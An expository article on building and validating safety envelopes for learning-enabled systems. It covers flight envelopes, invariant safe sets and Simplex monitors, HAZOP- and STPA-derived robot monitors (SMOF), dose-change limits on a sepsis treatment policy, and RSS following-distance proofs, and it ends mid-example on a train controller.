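# Safety Envelopes for Learning-Enabled Systems: Building Them from Hazard Analysis or from Normal Behaviour, and Keeping Them Valid

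## What a safety envelope is and why it is hard to draw

A safety envelope is a set of states or situations within which engineers treat a machine as safe to operate. The oldest and most familiar example is the flight envelope of an aircraft. Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a university textbook chapter, presents it as an area on a chart of airspeed against load factor. The load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight, so it is 1 in level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. Several limits enclose the area. The low-speed limit is the speed at which the wing stalls. This speed grows with the square root of the load factor, so an aircraft in that 60-degree turn stalls at a speed about 41 per cent higher than in level flight. The strength of the airframe sets the upper and lower limits on load factor, usually +2.5 and about −1 for a large airliner.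 The high-speed limit is a speed that the pilot must never exceed.

The structural line does not mark the point where the wing breaks. The rules demand an ultimate strength of at least 150 per cent of the limit load, so a wing with a limit of 2.5 has to hold at 3.75, and manufacturers check this by loading a complete airframe in a ground rig. The flight envelope is therefore an envelope of safe states: a set that should contain only safe states, and that engineers draw smaller than the true safe region to make sure of it. The mathematical name for such a set is an under-approximation. Engineers can draw this one with some confidence, because two quantities capture much of the danger, the physics behind both is old, and a wing can be bent on the ground until it fails. (Even so, each chart holds for one weight, and gusts need an envelope of their own.)

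A safety envelope is much harder to draw for a car that drives through city traffic using cameras and neural networks, because the car's safety depends on dozens of quantities, many of them about other people.

### The braking example

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, extended the idea of an envelope to learning-enabled systems. Their running example is an automated emergency braking system (EB), which monitors the road, assesses the situation and overrides the driver when a crash is imminent. Unnecessary braking can itself cause a crash, so the system has to avoid both braking without reason and failing to brake when it should.

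S is the set of states that the engineers know to be safe. A state is everything about the car and its surroundings, including other people and machines, that affects what happens next, such as positions, speeds and the grip of the road. EB(S) is the set of states into which the braking system can bring the car from a state in S. The safety problem then reduces to showing that EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking from a known safe state always ends in a known safe state. S may include states that a human driver could not handle, provided that the braking system can.

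The definition of S must exclude every state that is itself a harm, because the formula does not. The set of all crashed cars, for example, satisfies the formula because a crashed car stays crashed. The system must also never leave S.

The first condition alone would not be enough either. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It has not hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which here is 56 metres. Even with full braking, the car hits the wall after about a third of a second, still moving at 27 metres per second. The fastest it could safely go at 10 metres from the wall is about 12.6 metres per second.

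*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same example of a car and a wall to distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the car has not yet crashed. The safe set contains only those from which it can still avoid crashing, which for a car heading straight at a wall means a remaining distance of at least v²/(2b). States in the constraint set but outside the safe set are called inevitable collision states, because the car has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it.

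The smaller set is safe because it is invariant, which means that under the stated assumptions, if the system's state x is in the set at time t₀, it stays in the set at every later time. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) defines a safety envelope by the same two conditions, as a subset of the harmless states that is also invariant.

The envelope depends on what is assumed about the car's controller and brakes. Invariance is a property of the car and its controller together, as Hobbs and colleagues stress, so a set that is invariant under one controller may not be invariant under another. If the car in the example had half the braking power, its highest safe speed at 10 metres from the wall would drop from 12.6 to about 8.9 metres per second. The largest set that any permitted control could keep invariant is called the viability kernel. It has an exact formula in this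 one-dimensional example, but in few real cases.

Distance and speed are no longer enough once the machine can turn or the obstacle can move. For a mobile robot, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) adds orientation, motor limits, sensor range and the motion of obstacles. When obstacles move, the safe set changes over time and depends on their assumed motion. How hard a car can brake depends on the road surface and on how hard the car is turning, because its tyres share a limited grip between braking and cornering.

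So engineers usually draw an envelope that covers only part of the safe region. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff tightly under-approximate the regions in which a car can remain safe indefinitely, because the computation then grows only linearly with the number of other road users. Any such shortcut makes the envelope less permissive, meaning that it allows less useful behaviour. An envelope that contained only parked cars on private land would be very easy to defend but useless.

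### From the envelope to a machine that uses it

Rueß and Burton describe the systems they consider as a sense-plan-act loop. The sensing stage turns data such as camera images and radar echoes into a model of the surroundings. For the braking system, this model contains the positions, outlines and motion of nearby cars and cyclists. The planning stage uses the model to choose an action, and the last stage carries it out, which changes the surroundings that the sensors measure next. A learning-enabled component is any part of this loop whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data rather than written as rules. Today this is usually the neural network in the sensing stage, but planners and controllers can also be learned.

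One can then translate an envelope for the whole car into a requirement on the network. If the controller is conventional and well understood, one can work backwards from S to find which models of the surroundings would lead it to an action that keeps the car in S. Rueß and Burton call this set of models the weakest precondition, a term from computer science. The network is good enough if, for every real situation in S, it produces a model that belongs to this set. Misjudging the colour of the car ahead doesn't matter, but reporting 60 metres of clear road when there are 10 could lead the controller to take the car out of S. Rueß and Burton call the scheme an initial idea that still needs testing on real systems, and it requires somebody to have drawn S already.

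Engineers can also use an envelope without proving anything about the learned component. They add a monitor, which checks during operation whether the system is inside its envelope, and a fallback, a simpler and trusted controller or action that takes over if that check fails. This arrangement is called Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers try out new and complicated controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system was running. A shield is a related kind of monitor that replaces any proposed action that could take the system out of the envelope.

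A fallback of this kind very probably saved a pilot's life over Arizona in May 2016. A student in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system, installed less than two years before, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In Hobbs and colleagues' account, the pilot was the untrusted controller, and the monitor needed only the flight path, a map of the terrain and a recovery manoeuvre whose effect it could predict, not a model of the pilot's behaviour.

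Safety envelopes are attractive for learned components because checking the monitor and the fallback gets no harder as the network grows, and nobody has to repeat the check after retraining as long as the dynamics and sensing it relied on stay the same. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority so that it acts freely only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor should raise confidence in a system whose main controller already deserves some confidence.

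But in Rueß and Burton's view, taking the learned part off the safety-critical path works for a rather small class of systems and does little for machines that are supposed to be autonomous and to keep learning. The braking car shows one reason for doubt, because its monitor needs the distance to the obstacle, and if that distance comes from the same neural network, the network is back on the critical path. Later designs address this problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), for example, pairs an unverified part with a verified one for perception as well as for control.

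An envelope that is much too small can reduce safety as well as usefulness if it leads the operator to switch the system off. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out when a recovery would be a nuisance, pilots in a 1995 study flew at the ground from many angles and speeds and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded from these runs that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

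A safety envelope differs from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speed and so on) for which the maker declares the system fit. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on assistance for racing drivers, describes the domain as a "social contract" between the operator, the public and policymakers, because it clearly defines where the machine has to operate safely. The domain is a coarser limit than an envelope. A maker might declare a car fit for dry motorways in daylight at up to 130 km/h, and the car 10 metres from the wall could meet all of those conditions.

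### The situations nobody has identified

In an open environment, S is hard to write down partly because people do not know which situations belong in it. Rueß and Burton divide the operating context into four areas, drawing on a draft of ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that can arise even when no part is broken. The known safe area is the envelope. The known unsafe area contains dangers that engineers have identified, such as the short gap to the wall. The unknown safe area contains situations that would prove harmless if anyone examined them, and leaving them outside the envelope reduces permissiveness. The unknown unsafe area contains dangers that nobody has identified.

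Rueß and Burton illustrate how odd an unknown unsafe scenario can be with a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which they attribute to a rare combination of a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Engineers could design against this combination once the crash had revealed it, but until then it was one of an unknown number of undiscovered dangers. Rueß and Burton adopt the draft's aim of enlarging the known safe area, shrinking the known unsafe one, and discovering as many new unsafe scenarios as possible for a given amount of effort. Progress on the first two is visible, but counting the scenarios discovered does not directly measure how many remain.

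Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherent randomness, such as the scatter in braking distance over repeated stops on the same wet road. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as never having tried the brakes on that road, and more information can reduce it.

Extra effort therefore mainly reduces epistemic uncertainty, and unknown unsafe situations are its most troublesome form. They are also why engineers cannot simply copy the method used for flight envelopes. Engineers build learning-enabled systems largely for settings whose details they cannot know in advance, and those settings change after the system enters service.

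### Two routes, and two different sets

Rueß and Burton wrote that engineers had "very little knowledge on how to systematically construct safety envelopes". Their open challenges include how to construct and maintain envelopes, "either deductively from safety analysis or inductively from safe nominal behavior", and how to minimise the related uncertainties with a given level of effort. The deductive route begins with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm, using an established method such as HAZOP or STPA. The inductive route begins with records of nominal behaviour, which is what the system does when nothing is wrong.

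Hazard analysis and normal behaviour do not, by themselves, lead to the same envelope. Rueß and Burton define a safety envelope as an under-approximation of the states that are sufficiently safe, with a risk and safety analysis to decide what counts as sufficient. As a promising way to learn envelopes from data, they cite *Safety Envelope for Security* (2014), in which Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues define a safety envelope as any over-approximation of the states that the system can reach under nominal conditions. Tiwari and colleagues wanted to detect attackers who feed a vehicle false sensor readings, so their method learns relations that hold among the sensors in ordinary running, for instance that two speed sensors agree, and raises an alarm when a relation fails.

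This second kind is an envelope of normal states. It should contain every state that occurs in normal operation, so engineers draw it larger than the region their data covers. An envelope of safe states that is too large includes dangerous states, and one that is too small interferes with useful work. If an envelope of normal states is too large, attacks and faults go unnoticed, and if it is too small, it produces false alarms. A cautious engineer therefore shrinks an envelope of safe states but enlarges an envelope of normal states when false alarms are the concern.

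Neither kind of envelope implies the other. Let T be the set of truly safe states and N the set of normal ones. The first kind of envelope lies inside T and the second contains N, but this doesn't determine whether the second lies inside T. Suppose a driver follows 15 metres behind another car at 30 metres per second every working day for a year, without an accident. The records are normal. But if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and the driver needs one second to react, he travels 30 metres before he starts to brake, and with equally good brakes he hits it. A state can also be safe but abnormal. Tiwari and colleagues point out that a detector trained on a road will probably raise many false alarms on sand, although driving on sand is not in itself dangerous.

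Rueß and Burton did write "safe nominal behavior", and if all the recorded behaviour was safe, then N lies inside T. Even then, the margin that the learning method adds around the data may extend beyond T. Somebody also has to establish that the recorded behaviour was safe. A record without accidents is not enough to establish this, just as the car 10 metres from the wall is not safe merely because it has not hit anything yet.

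## Deriving limits from a hazard analysis

Supporters of the deductive route argue that an envelope exists to keep people from getting hurt, so each limit should rule out a particular way of hurting them, and the engineers should be able to say which. If a factory robot's speed limit is derived from the hazard of its arm striking a worker, anyone who wants to raise the limit knows which danger to reconsider. Certification also requires this traceability. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, point out that the safety standards IEC 61508 (electronic systems in general) and ISO 26262 (road vehicles) require evidence that runs from the requirements through the design to the implementation. Because the analysis works from a design rather than from operating records, engineers can begin it before the machine exists,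 while changes still cost little.

### Two ways to search for hazards

HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A team of specialists divides the system into elements and lists the attributes of each, such as a flow, a message or its timing. The team then combines these attributes with standard guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than". Each combination suggests a deviation from what the designers intended. Where the deviation makes sense, the team writes down its effects, causes and possible remedies. The process is tedious, but it makes people consider failures that had not occurred to them.

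Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, give an example from a factory robot that works beside people. The element is the step in which the robot presents its gripper to the user, the attribute is timing and the guide word is "later". If the arm comes out late, the user may have stopped paying attention, and the gripper may hit them. The team rated the severity as serious.

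STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) is newer and treats safety as a control problem. Accidents can then happen although no part has broken, because sound parts interact badly. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, set out its five steps. The analysts define the accidents and hazards, draw the control structure (who commands what, and what feedback comes back), identify unsafe control actions, work out scenarios that could cause them, and derive safety requirements. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

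- the controller does not give it when the situation needs it;
- the controller gives it when it creates a hazard;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

For an emergency braking system, the unsafe actions are failing to brake as the car closes on a pedestrian, braking hard on an empty road, braking late, and releasing the brakes while a crash is still imminent. Whether an action is unsafe depends on the context. As Gautham and colleagues note, braking that is early enough on a dry road may be too late on snow.

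HAZOP is easier to carry out and explain, while STPA arguably copes better with complex systems. Both produce a table of sentences, which a monitor can't check, so somebody has to turn a sentence such as "the gripper may hit the user" into a limit on quantities the machine can measure.

### From a hazard to a rule

LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) for this task. It produces rules for an independent monitor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary. Masson (2019) works through the whole process on real machines in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*.

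It begins with HAZOP-UML, which applies the guide words to UML diagrams, a standard way of drawing how users and software interact. The engineers then select the hazards that a monitor could address and rewrite each as an invariant, a formula over observable variables that must always hold. For instance, the hazard "dangerous velocity" becomes v < v_max. If no sensor measures the quantity in the formula, the engineers learn early that the robot needs another sensor.

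The rewriting has no set method. Masson says that engineers do it by hand, relying on their expertise, and that they sometimes break a hazard down into its preconditions, not all of which may translate. The main attraction of this route is that each limit can be traced back to a harm, but a step in the middle of that trace depends on judgement.

Each invariant divides the robot's states into three groups. A catastrophic state violates the invariant, and the model assumes that the robot can't recover from it. A warning state is one step away from a catastrophic one. All other states are safe, and the robot can't get from a safe state to a catastrophic one without passing through a warning state. For speed, the warning band runs from v_max minus a margin up to v_max. A worst-case analysis of the robot's dynamics and the monitor's reaction time determines the margin. Suppose, for illustration,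 that the robot can gain at most 1 metre per second every second and that the brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after it enters the band. Its speed can rise by 0.3 metres per second in that time, so the margin has to be at least that wide.

The engineers next list the interventions the monitor can make, such as applying the brakes, locking an arm or blocking a command. They describe each one's effect and the conditions under which it works. For example, braking keeps the speed below v_max only if the robot has just entered the warning band. If the robot has been there for a while, its speed may already be just below the limit, and braking would come too late.

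A system can satisfy an invariant in this sense and still be bound to violate it. The car 10 metres from the wall satisfied the formula "no collision" but was bound to crash. A strategy, which assigns interventions to the warning states, can turn the formula into an invariant set, which the robot never leaves. SMOF searches through the possible assignments and passes the candidates to NuSMV, a model checker (a program that examines every state a finite model can reach). A strategy has to pass two tests. The first is safety, meaning that the robot can never reach a catastrophic state.

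The second is permissiveness, which SMOF defines as AG(EF(s)) for every non-catastrophic state s. This requires that the robot can still reach s from any state it gets into. A monitor that holds the brakes on for ever meets the safety requirement but not this one, because the robot can never again reach a state in which it moves. SMOF also has a weaker version, EF(s), which only requires that the robot can reach s from its starting state. The weaker version allows an emergency stop that the robot cannot undo by itself, which the full version rules out.

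Because SMOF builds a strategy for each invariant separately, the engineers must then check that the strategies don't conflict. Masson's example is a car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic both rules could apply at once. The engineers list the pairs of interventions that must never coincide, and the model checker searches for a state in which they do. It also tests permissiveness again, since one rule may make states unreachable that another had left reachable.

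### Two robots

LAAS-CNRS tried SMOF on a Kuka robot, a mobile platform with an arm that carries objects around a factory among workers. The HAZOP-UML analysis produced 100 lines with a severity above zero, from which the engineers extracted 13 invariants. The monitor could handle seven of them. Masson re-examines two, and in both cases the first attempt failed.

One invariant required that the arm not extend beyond the platform while the platform moves faster than a set speed. With only the brakes available, the safe strategy was to brake whenever the platform approached that speed. This also stopped the robot from driving fast with its arm folded, which is harmless, so the strategy was safe but not permissive. The engineers gave the monitor a second intervention, blocking the arm from extending, and SMOF then found a strategy that was both safe and permissive: brake if the arm is out, and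 block the arm if the platform is going fast with the arm folded. Masson adds that the original strategy would have been good enough if the robot never needed to drive that fast. Much of the thesis is therefore about letting engineers specify which states a robot's tasks require.

The other invariant concerned open-topped boxes, whose contents could fall on somebody if the robot tilted them too far. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it couldn't stop the robot from picking up a box with a gripper that was already tilted, so no safe strategy existed. The engineers tried two remedies. The first was to apply the invariant only outside the storage area, because the industrial partner judged that parts falling from a low height inside it were not very dangerous. The second was to let the monitor lock the gripper open while the arm was tilted, which made a safe strategy possible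 without weakening the invariant.

Even a thorough hazard analysis leaves much of a robot's safety outside its envelope. The French company Sterela was developing a robot to measure the brightness of airport runway lights. Its operator stands at the end of the runway with a tablet and can't see the robot. Masson and the company's engineers applied the guide words to 47 messages and 24 conditions and got 1,623 deviations. They interpreted 226 of these, found that 97 had a severity above zero, and condensed those into ten hazards. They assigned four hazards to the monitor, turned five into operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm which runway the robot will check, and passed one to the designers of the mechanical structure.

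The speed invariant caused no trouble. The other three changed the design or the demands on it:

- **Clearing the runway.** If an aircraft had to make an emergency landing, the robot was originally supposed to drive itself away. The analysis showed that this would require certifying everything from the navigation to the battery. The engineers decided that the operator would fetch the robot instead, which is possible only if the operator knows where it is. The invariant became that the robot must not move while communication is down.
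- **Prohibited zones.** The monitor's only intervention was a full stop. A robot that has stopped near the edge of a zone can't get away again, so no strategy met the full permissiveness condition. The engineers accepted the weaker one, and a person has to move the robot and restart it.
- **Collisions.** The lamps are obstacles too, and the robot has to pass a sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above them. Its two laser scanners could not distinguish a lamp from a taller obstacle such as a person, so the engineers added a third scanner on the arm that carries the sensor. A full stop near every obstacle would still have made measurement impossible. After several rounds of discussion they added an intervention that keeps the robot from turning towards the lamps, which works because lamps don't move.

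The distance at which the robot must stop for a person is derived from the worst case. An operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway, so the worst case is a pedestrian walking towards the robot at 5 km/h (about 1.4 m/s) while the robot moves at its top measuring speed, which is the same. Sterela calculated the real threshold, but this example uses an invented reaction time of 0.3 seconds and an invented deceleration of 2 m/s². The gap would shrink by 0.84 metres before braking starts. The robot would then take 0.7 seconds and 0.49 metres to stop while the pedestrian covered another 0.98 metres, so the threshold would be about 2.3 metres.

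Collisions also showed the limits of SMOF. With a single idealised obstacle, the model had 16 warning states, and the tool found a strategy. A more realistic model, in which obstacles could occupy several zones around the robot at once, had 94. A complete search of this model did not finish in a reasonable time, and a faster but incomplete search stopped after four minutes without finding a strategy. Masson then wrote by hand the strategy that the simple model had suggested, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and permissive. The strategies for all four invariants also passed the consistency check.

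SMOF failed at first on four of the six invariants that Masson describes. These failures were useful at the design stage because each exposed a missing sensor, a missing intervention or an excessive demand before anybody was at risk. The final guarantee is narrower than it may look, though, because NuSMV checks a model that uses bands such as "near" and "far" instead of distances in metres. The check assumes that the margins are wide enough and that the scanners detect what is there. Confirming that the margins are wide enough requires a proof about the robot's motion.

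### Where to put the monitors

SMOF guards quantities such as speed and distance, which change only after something inside the machine has gone wrong. Gautham and colleagues used STPA on a simulated emergency braking system to catch faults earlier. Radar and camera data give the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead, and the braking controller responds with a warning, then two stages of partial braking, then full braking. The controller also sends a status signal to the speed controller, which should then release the throttle.

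The STPA produced a scenario in which the car brakes and accelerates at the same time, with three possible causes: the speed controller ignores the status signal, the signal arrives late, or the braking controller never updates it. Gautham and colleagues wrote a separate check for each cause and placed it where the fault would arise. For example, a monitor at the braking controller flags an error if the car is decelerating sharply while the status signal still reads zero.

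They then injected faults into the simulation. When they corrupted the status signal, the gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The monitor at the braking controller raised the alarm well before that. The monitors on the network and at the speed controller detected nothing, because both parts were working correctly on a false signal. In a second test, a simulated attacker injected sporadic messages into the car's internal network, which delayed the distance data. The network monitor detected this first, followed by the braking controller's monitor as the effects spread.

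The case for placing monitors at several levels is convincing. The tests confirm that the monitors can detect the faults their designers had in mind, but they provide little evidence of how many hazards the analysis finds, because the injected faults came from the same scenarios that were used to derive the monitors.

### Extending the methods to learned components

The braking example did not depend on a neural network. Analysts using HAZOP or STPA need to know what each part should do. A network's failures may originate in its training data, before the system operates. Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to learning-enabled systems and found that all but two modelled only the system in operation.

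HILLS, the method that Qi, Conmy and colleagues propose, extends HAZOP to three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the layers inside the network. It adds guide words such as "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which covers tampering by an attacker. The example is an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object-detection network. At the system level, "no action" leads to an erratic path. One cause is missing camera data, and one remedy is an acoustic guidance system. At the development level, "wrong label" leads to poor accuracy, which Qi, Conmy and colleagues call a latent hazard because it can't hurt anyone until it reaches the hardware. Inside the network, unsuitable settings can make a layer lose information from the image.

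Qi, Dong and colleagues' DeepSTPA does much the same for STPA. It treats the developers and their tools as part of the control structure, so an incomplete reward function, which defines a learning system's goal, counts as an unsafe control action, just as late braking does. In a comparison on a braking system with a learned controller, its designers rated DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes and ordinary STPA as partial, but they also rated DeepSTPA as more complex and more expensive. The comparison does not report how many hazards one method found and the other missed.

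These extensions mostly produce advice to developers to check the labels, choose suitable settings and use more varied training data. This advice may well improve the network, but none of it is a limit that a monitor could check while the vehicle is moving, and the advice to check the labels would apply to almost any network. Deriving an envelope for a learned component from a hazard analysis requires something more specific.

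### A limit on a learned treatment policy

A more specific example comes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The best doses are uncertain, and several groups have trained dosing policies on hospital records using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring the highest reward (here, mainly for survival). In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) examined one such policy with SHARD, a method related to HAZOP that is applied to flows of information. Their team had two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers.

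Using the guide word "incorrect", the team identified the hazard of a sudden change between two consecutive vasopressor doses. The body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a doctor who trusts the computer too much. Five of these were in the design and training of the model. The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be about as rare as in clinicians' own practice. Five lower-level requirements covered matters such as the model's inputs and reward.

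The policy chose among five dose levels, with medians from 0 to 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The team counted a change of more than 0.75 as hazardous, which means a jump between no drug and the highest level in one step, in either direction. Among 2,160 test patients, clinicians had made such a jump for 60 (3 per cent), while the learned policy recommended one for 756 (35 per cent). The developers had by then addressed all five lower-level requirements, but measuring the dose changes showed that the policy still failed the main one.

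Jia and colleagues gave the model the change from the previous dose as an input and added a penalty to the function that training minimises: λ·max(|V| − 0.75, 0), where V is the recommended dose minus the previous one and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with any excess. After retraining, the number of patients with a hazardous jump fell from 756 to 170 (8 per cent of the total). The policy also recommended vasopressors less often. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the same work, gives the rate as 24 per cent of the time, down from 38, compared with 15 for the clinicians.

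The team considered the main requirement met, although 8 per cent is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. Unlike a shield, a penalty discourages a jump without forbidding it. The threshold is also questionable, because a jump from the second-lowest level to the highest, which is 0.746 judging by the medians, just escapes the penalty and is unlikely to be much safer than the jumps that incur it. All these figures come from replaying old records, and in the planned workflow a doctor would make the final decision. Even so, the deductive route worked here as its supporters intend. The developers named a hazard, set a measurable limit and achieved a large improvement that they would probably not have looked for otherwise. Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, go further by combining constraints during training with a safety filter at run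 time.

Choosing a numerical limit can be harder than naming the hazard. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses expert opinion and the medical literature to define four unsafe decisions for the AI Clinician, a related system. One is giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient whose mean arterial pressure is below 55 millimetres of mercury. Clinicians had made at least one of these decisions at 2.2 per cent of the 984,269 recorded decision points. After retraining with penalties, the AI Clinician did so at 1.9 per cent, a relative reduction of 12 per cent.

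But in the low-pressure cases, clinicians took the "unsafe" course 54 per cent of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and acknowledge that medicine has no clear threshold for low blood pressure. The hazard analysis cannot show whether doctors often make a dangerous mistake or the limit excludes many states that are acceptable for some patients.

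### Language models as analysts

All of this takes a lot of expert time, and researchers have been testing whether language models can do part of the work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues describe an open-source tool they built to automate several STPA tasks. They tested it on analyses that engineers and researchers had made for real systems and reported high accuracy.

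*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compares how five models carried out STPA on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and the automatic landing of a drone. All five completed all three analyses, but Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o only 45. Counting distinct themes instead narrows the gap from fourfold to about twofold (11.7 against 5.3), so much of the extra length elaborates on the same concerns. Four of the models were run repeatedly and gave fairly stable counts, which varied by at most 12 per cent in eleven of twelve combinations of model and system. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones. More importantly, these figures measure only how much a model writes. They don't show whether the hazards are real, which ones are missing, or whether a list of 183 buries the important items.

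*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends treating such models as assistants that may draft specifications and monitors. Engineers should then check that each draft is free of contradictions, traces back to a system requirement and fits the system's observed behaviour. SMOF already includes a check of this sort, since NuSMV could test a rule from a language model just as it tested the collision strategy that Masson wrote by hand. NuSMV can't check the list of hazards, though, because a model checker only tests the invariants it is given.

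## Proving limits from equations of motion

Equations of motion can show whether a margin such as Masson's "near" band is wide enough. Once engineers have identified a hazard such as a collision through hazard analysis, they model how the machine moves, assume a worst case for how others behave, and calculate the states from which they can no longer rule out a collision. They can then prove that a machine that starts inside the resulting envelope of safe states and obeys the prescribed rule never leaves it, provided the assumptions hold.

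### A following distance with a proof

One of the best-known examples is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, since no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, can do nothing if another car swerves into it. Its inventors present RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, built on five common-sense rules, one of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

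To turn this rule into a distance, suppose that a rear car at speed v_r follows a front car at speed v_f, and that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as RSS assumes it can, with deceleration b_max. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes. In the worst case it is speeding up during that time, with the highest acceleration a that the rules allow. It then brakes with at least b_min until it stops. Three distances matter:

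- During the response time the rear car covers v_r·ρ + aρ²/2.
- It is then moving at v_r + aρ, and stopping from that speed takes (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min). This is the v²/(2b) of the car and the wall.
- The front car also moves while it stops, by v_f²/(2b_max), which gives the rear car that much extra room.

The safe distance is therefore

d_min = v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

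or zero if this comes out negative.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, which is enough because RSS assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. If the rear car brakes harder, the gap can be smallest while both are still moving. *ScenePilot* (2026), which describes a generator of critical driving scenarios, therefore writes the exact braking boundary as the larger of two bounds.

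Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres. If the rear car is certain to brake at 6 m/s² or more instead of 4, the distance falls to 36.3 metres. With the original response and braking values, the commuter who followed 15 metres behind another car at 30 metres per second should have kept about 103 metres.

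Small changes in the assumptions also affect the result. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachability analysis to check driving decisions proposed by a language model, and applies a safe-distance rule based on German traffic regulations. Its formula omits acceleration during the response time and gives 45 metres with the same numbers.

When the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the rear car to continue for the response time, accelerating at no more than a, and then requires it to brake with at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over dangerous episodes. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. When it becomes unsafe, the gap equals d_min, which is defined to be just large enough for the prescribed response. Each episode therefore ends without a collision, and the next one again begins from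 a safe gap.

A car applies the rules to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration, so the computation grows linearly with the number of neighbours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions to allow this. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, two limits could conflict, as in Masson's example of the car in dense traffic.

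Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the argument by machine with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer control with continuous motion. They proved that the distance is sufficient and also minimal, since some permitted behaviour ends in a collision if the cars start even slightly closer. Their proofs cover cars in one lane, driving in the same or opposite directions, but not sideways movement.

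### A train that accelerates only while it can still stop

KeYmaera X works in differential dynamic logic, a language for describing a controller together with the differential equations of the thing it controls. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain it with a train at position x and speed v that must not pass a point e, which the network's scheduler assigns. At least once every T seconds the controller chooses between braking with deceleration B and accelerating with A. It may always brake. It may accelerate only if

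x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

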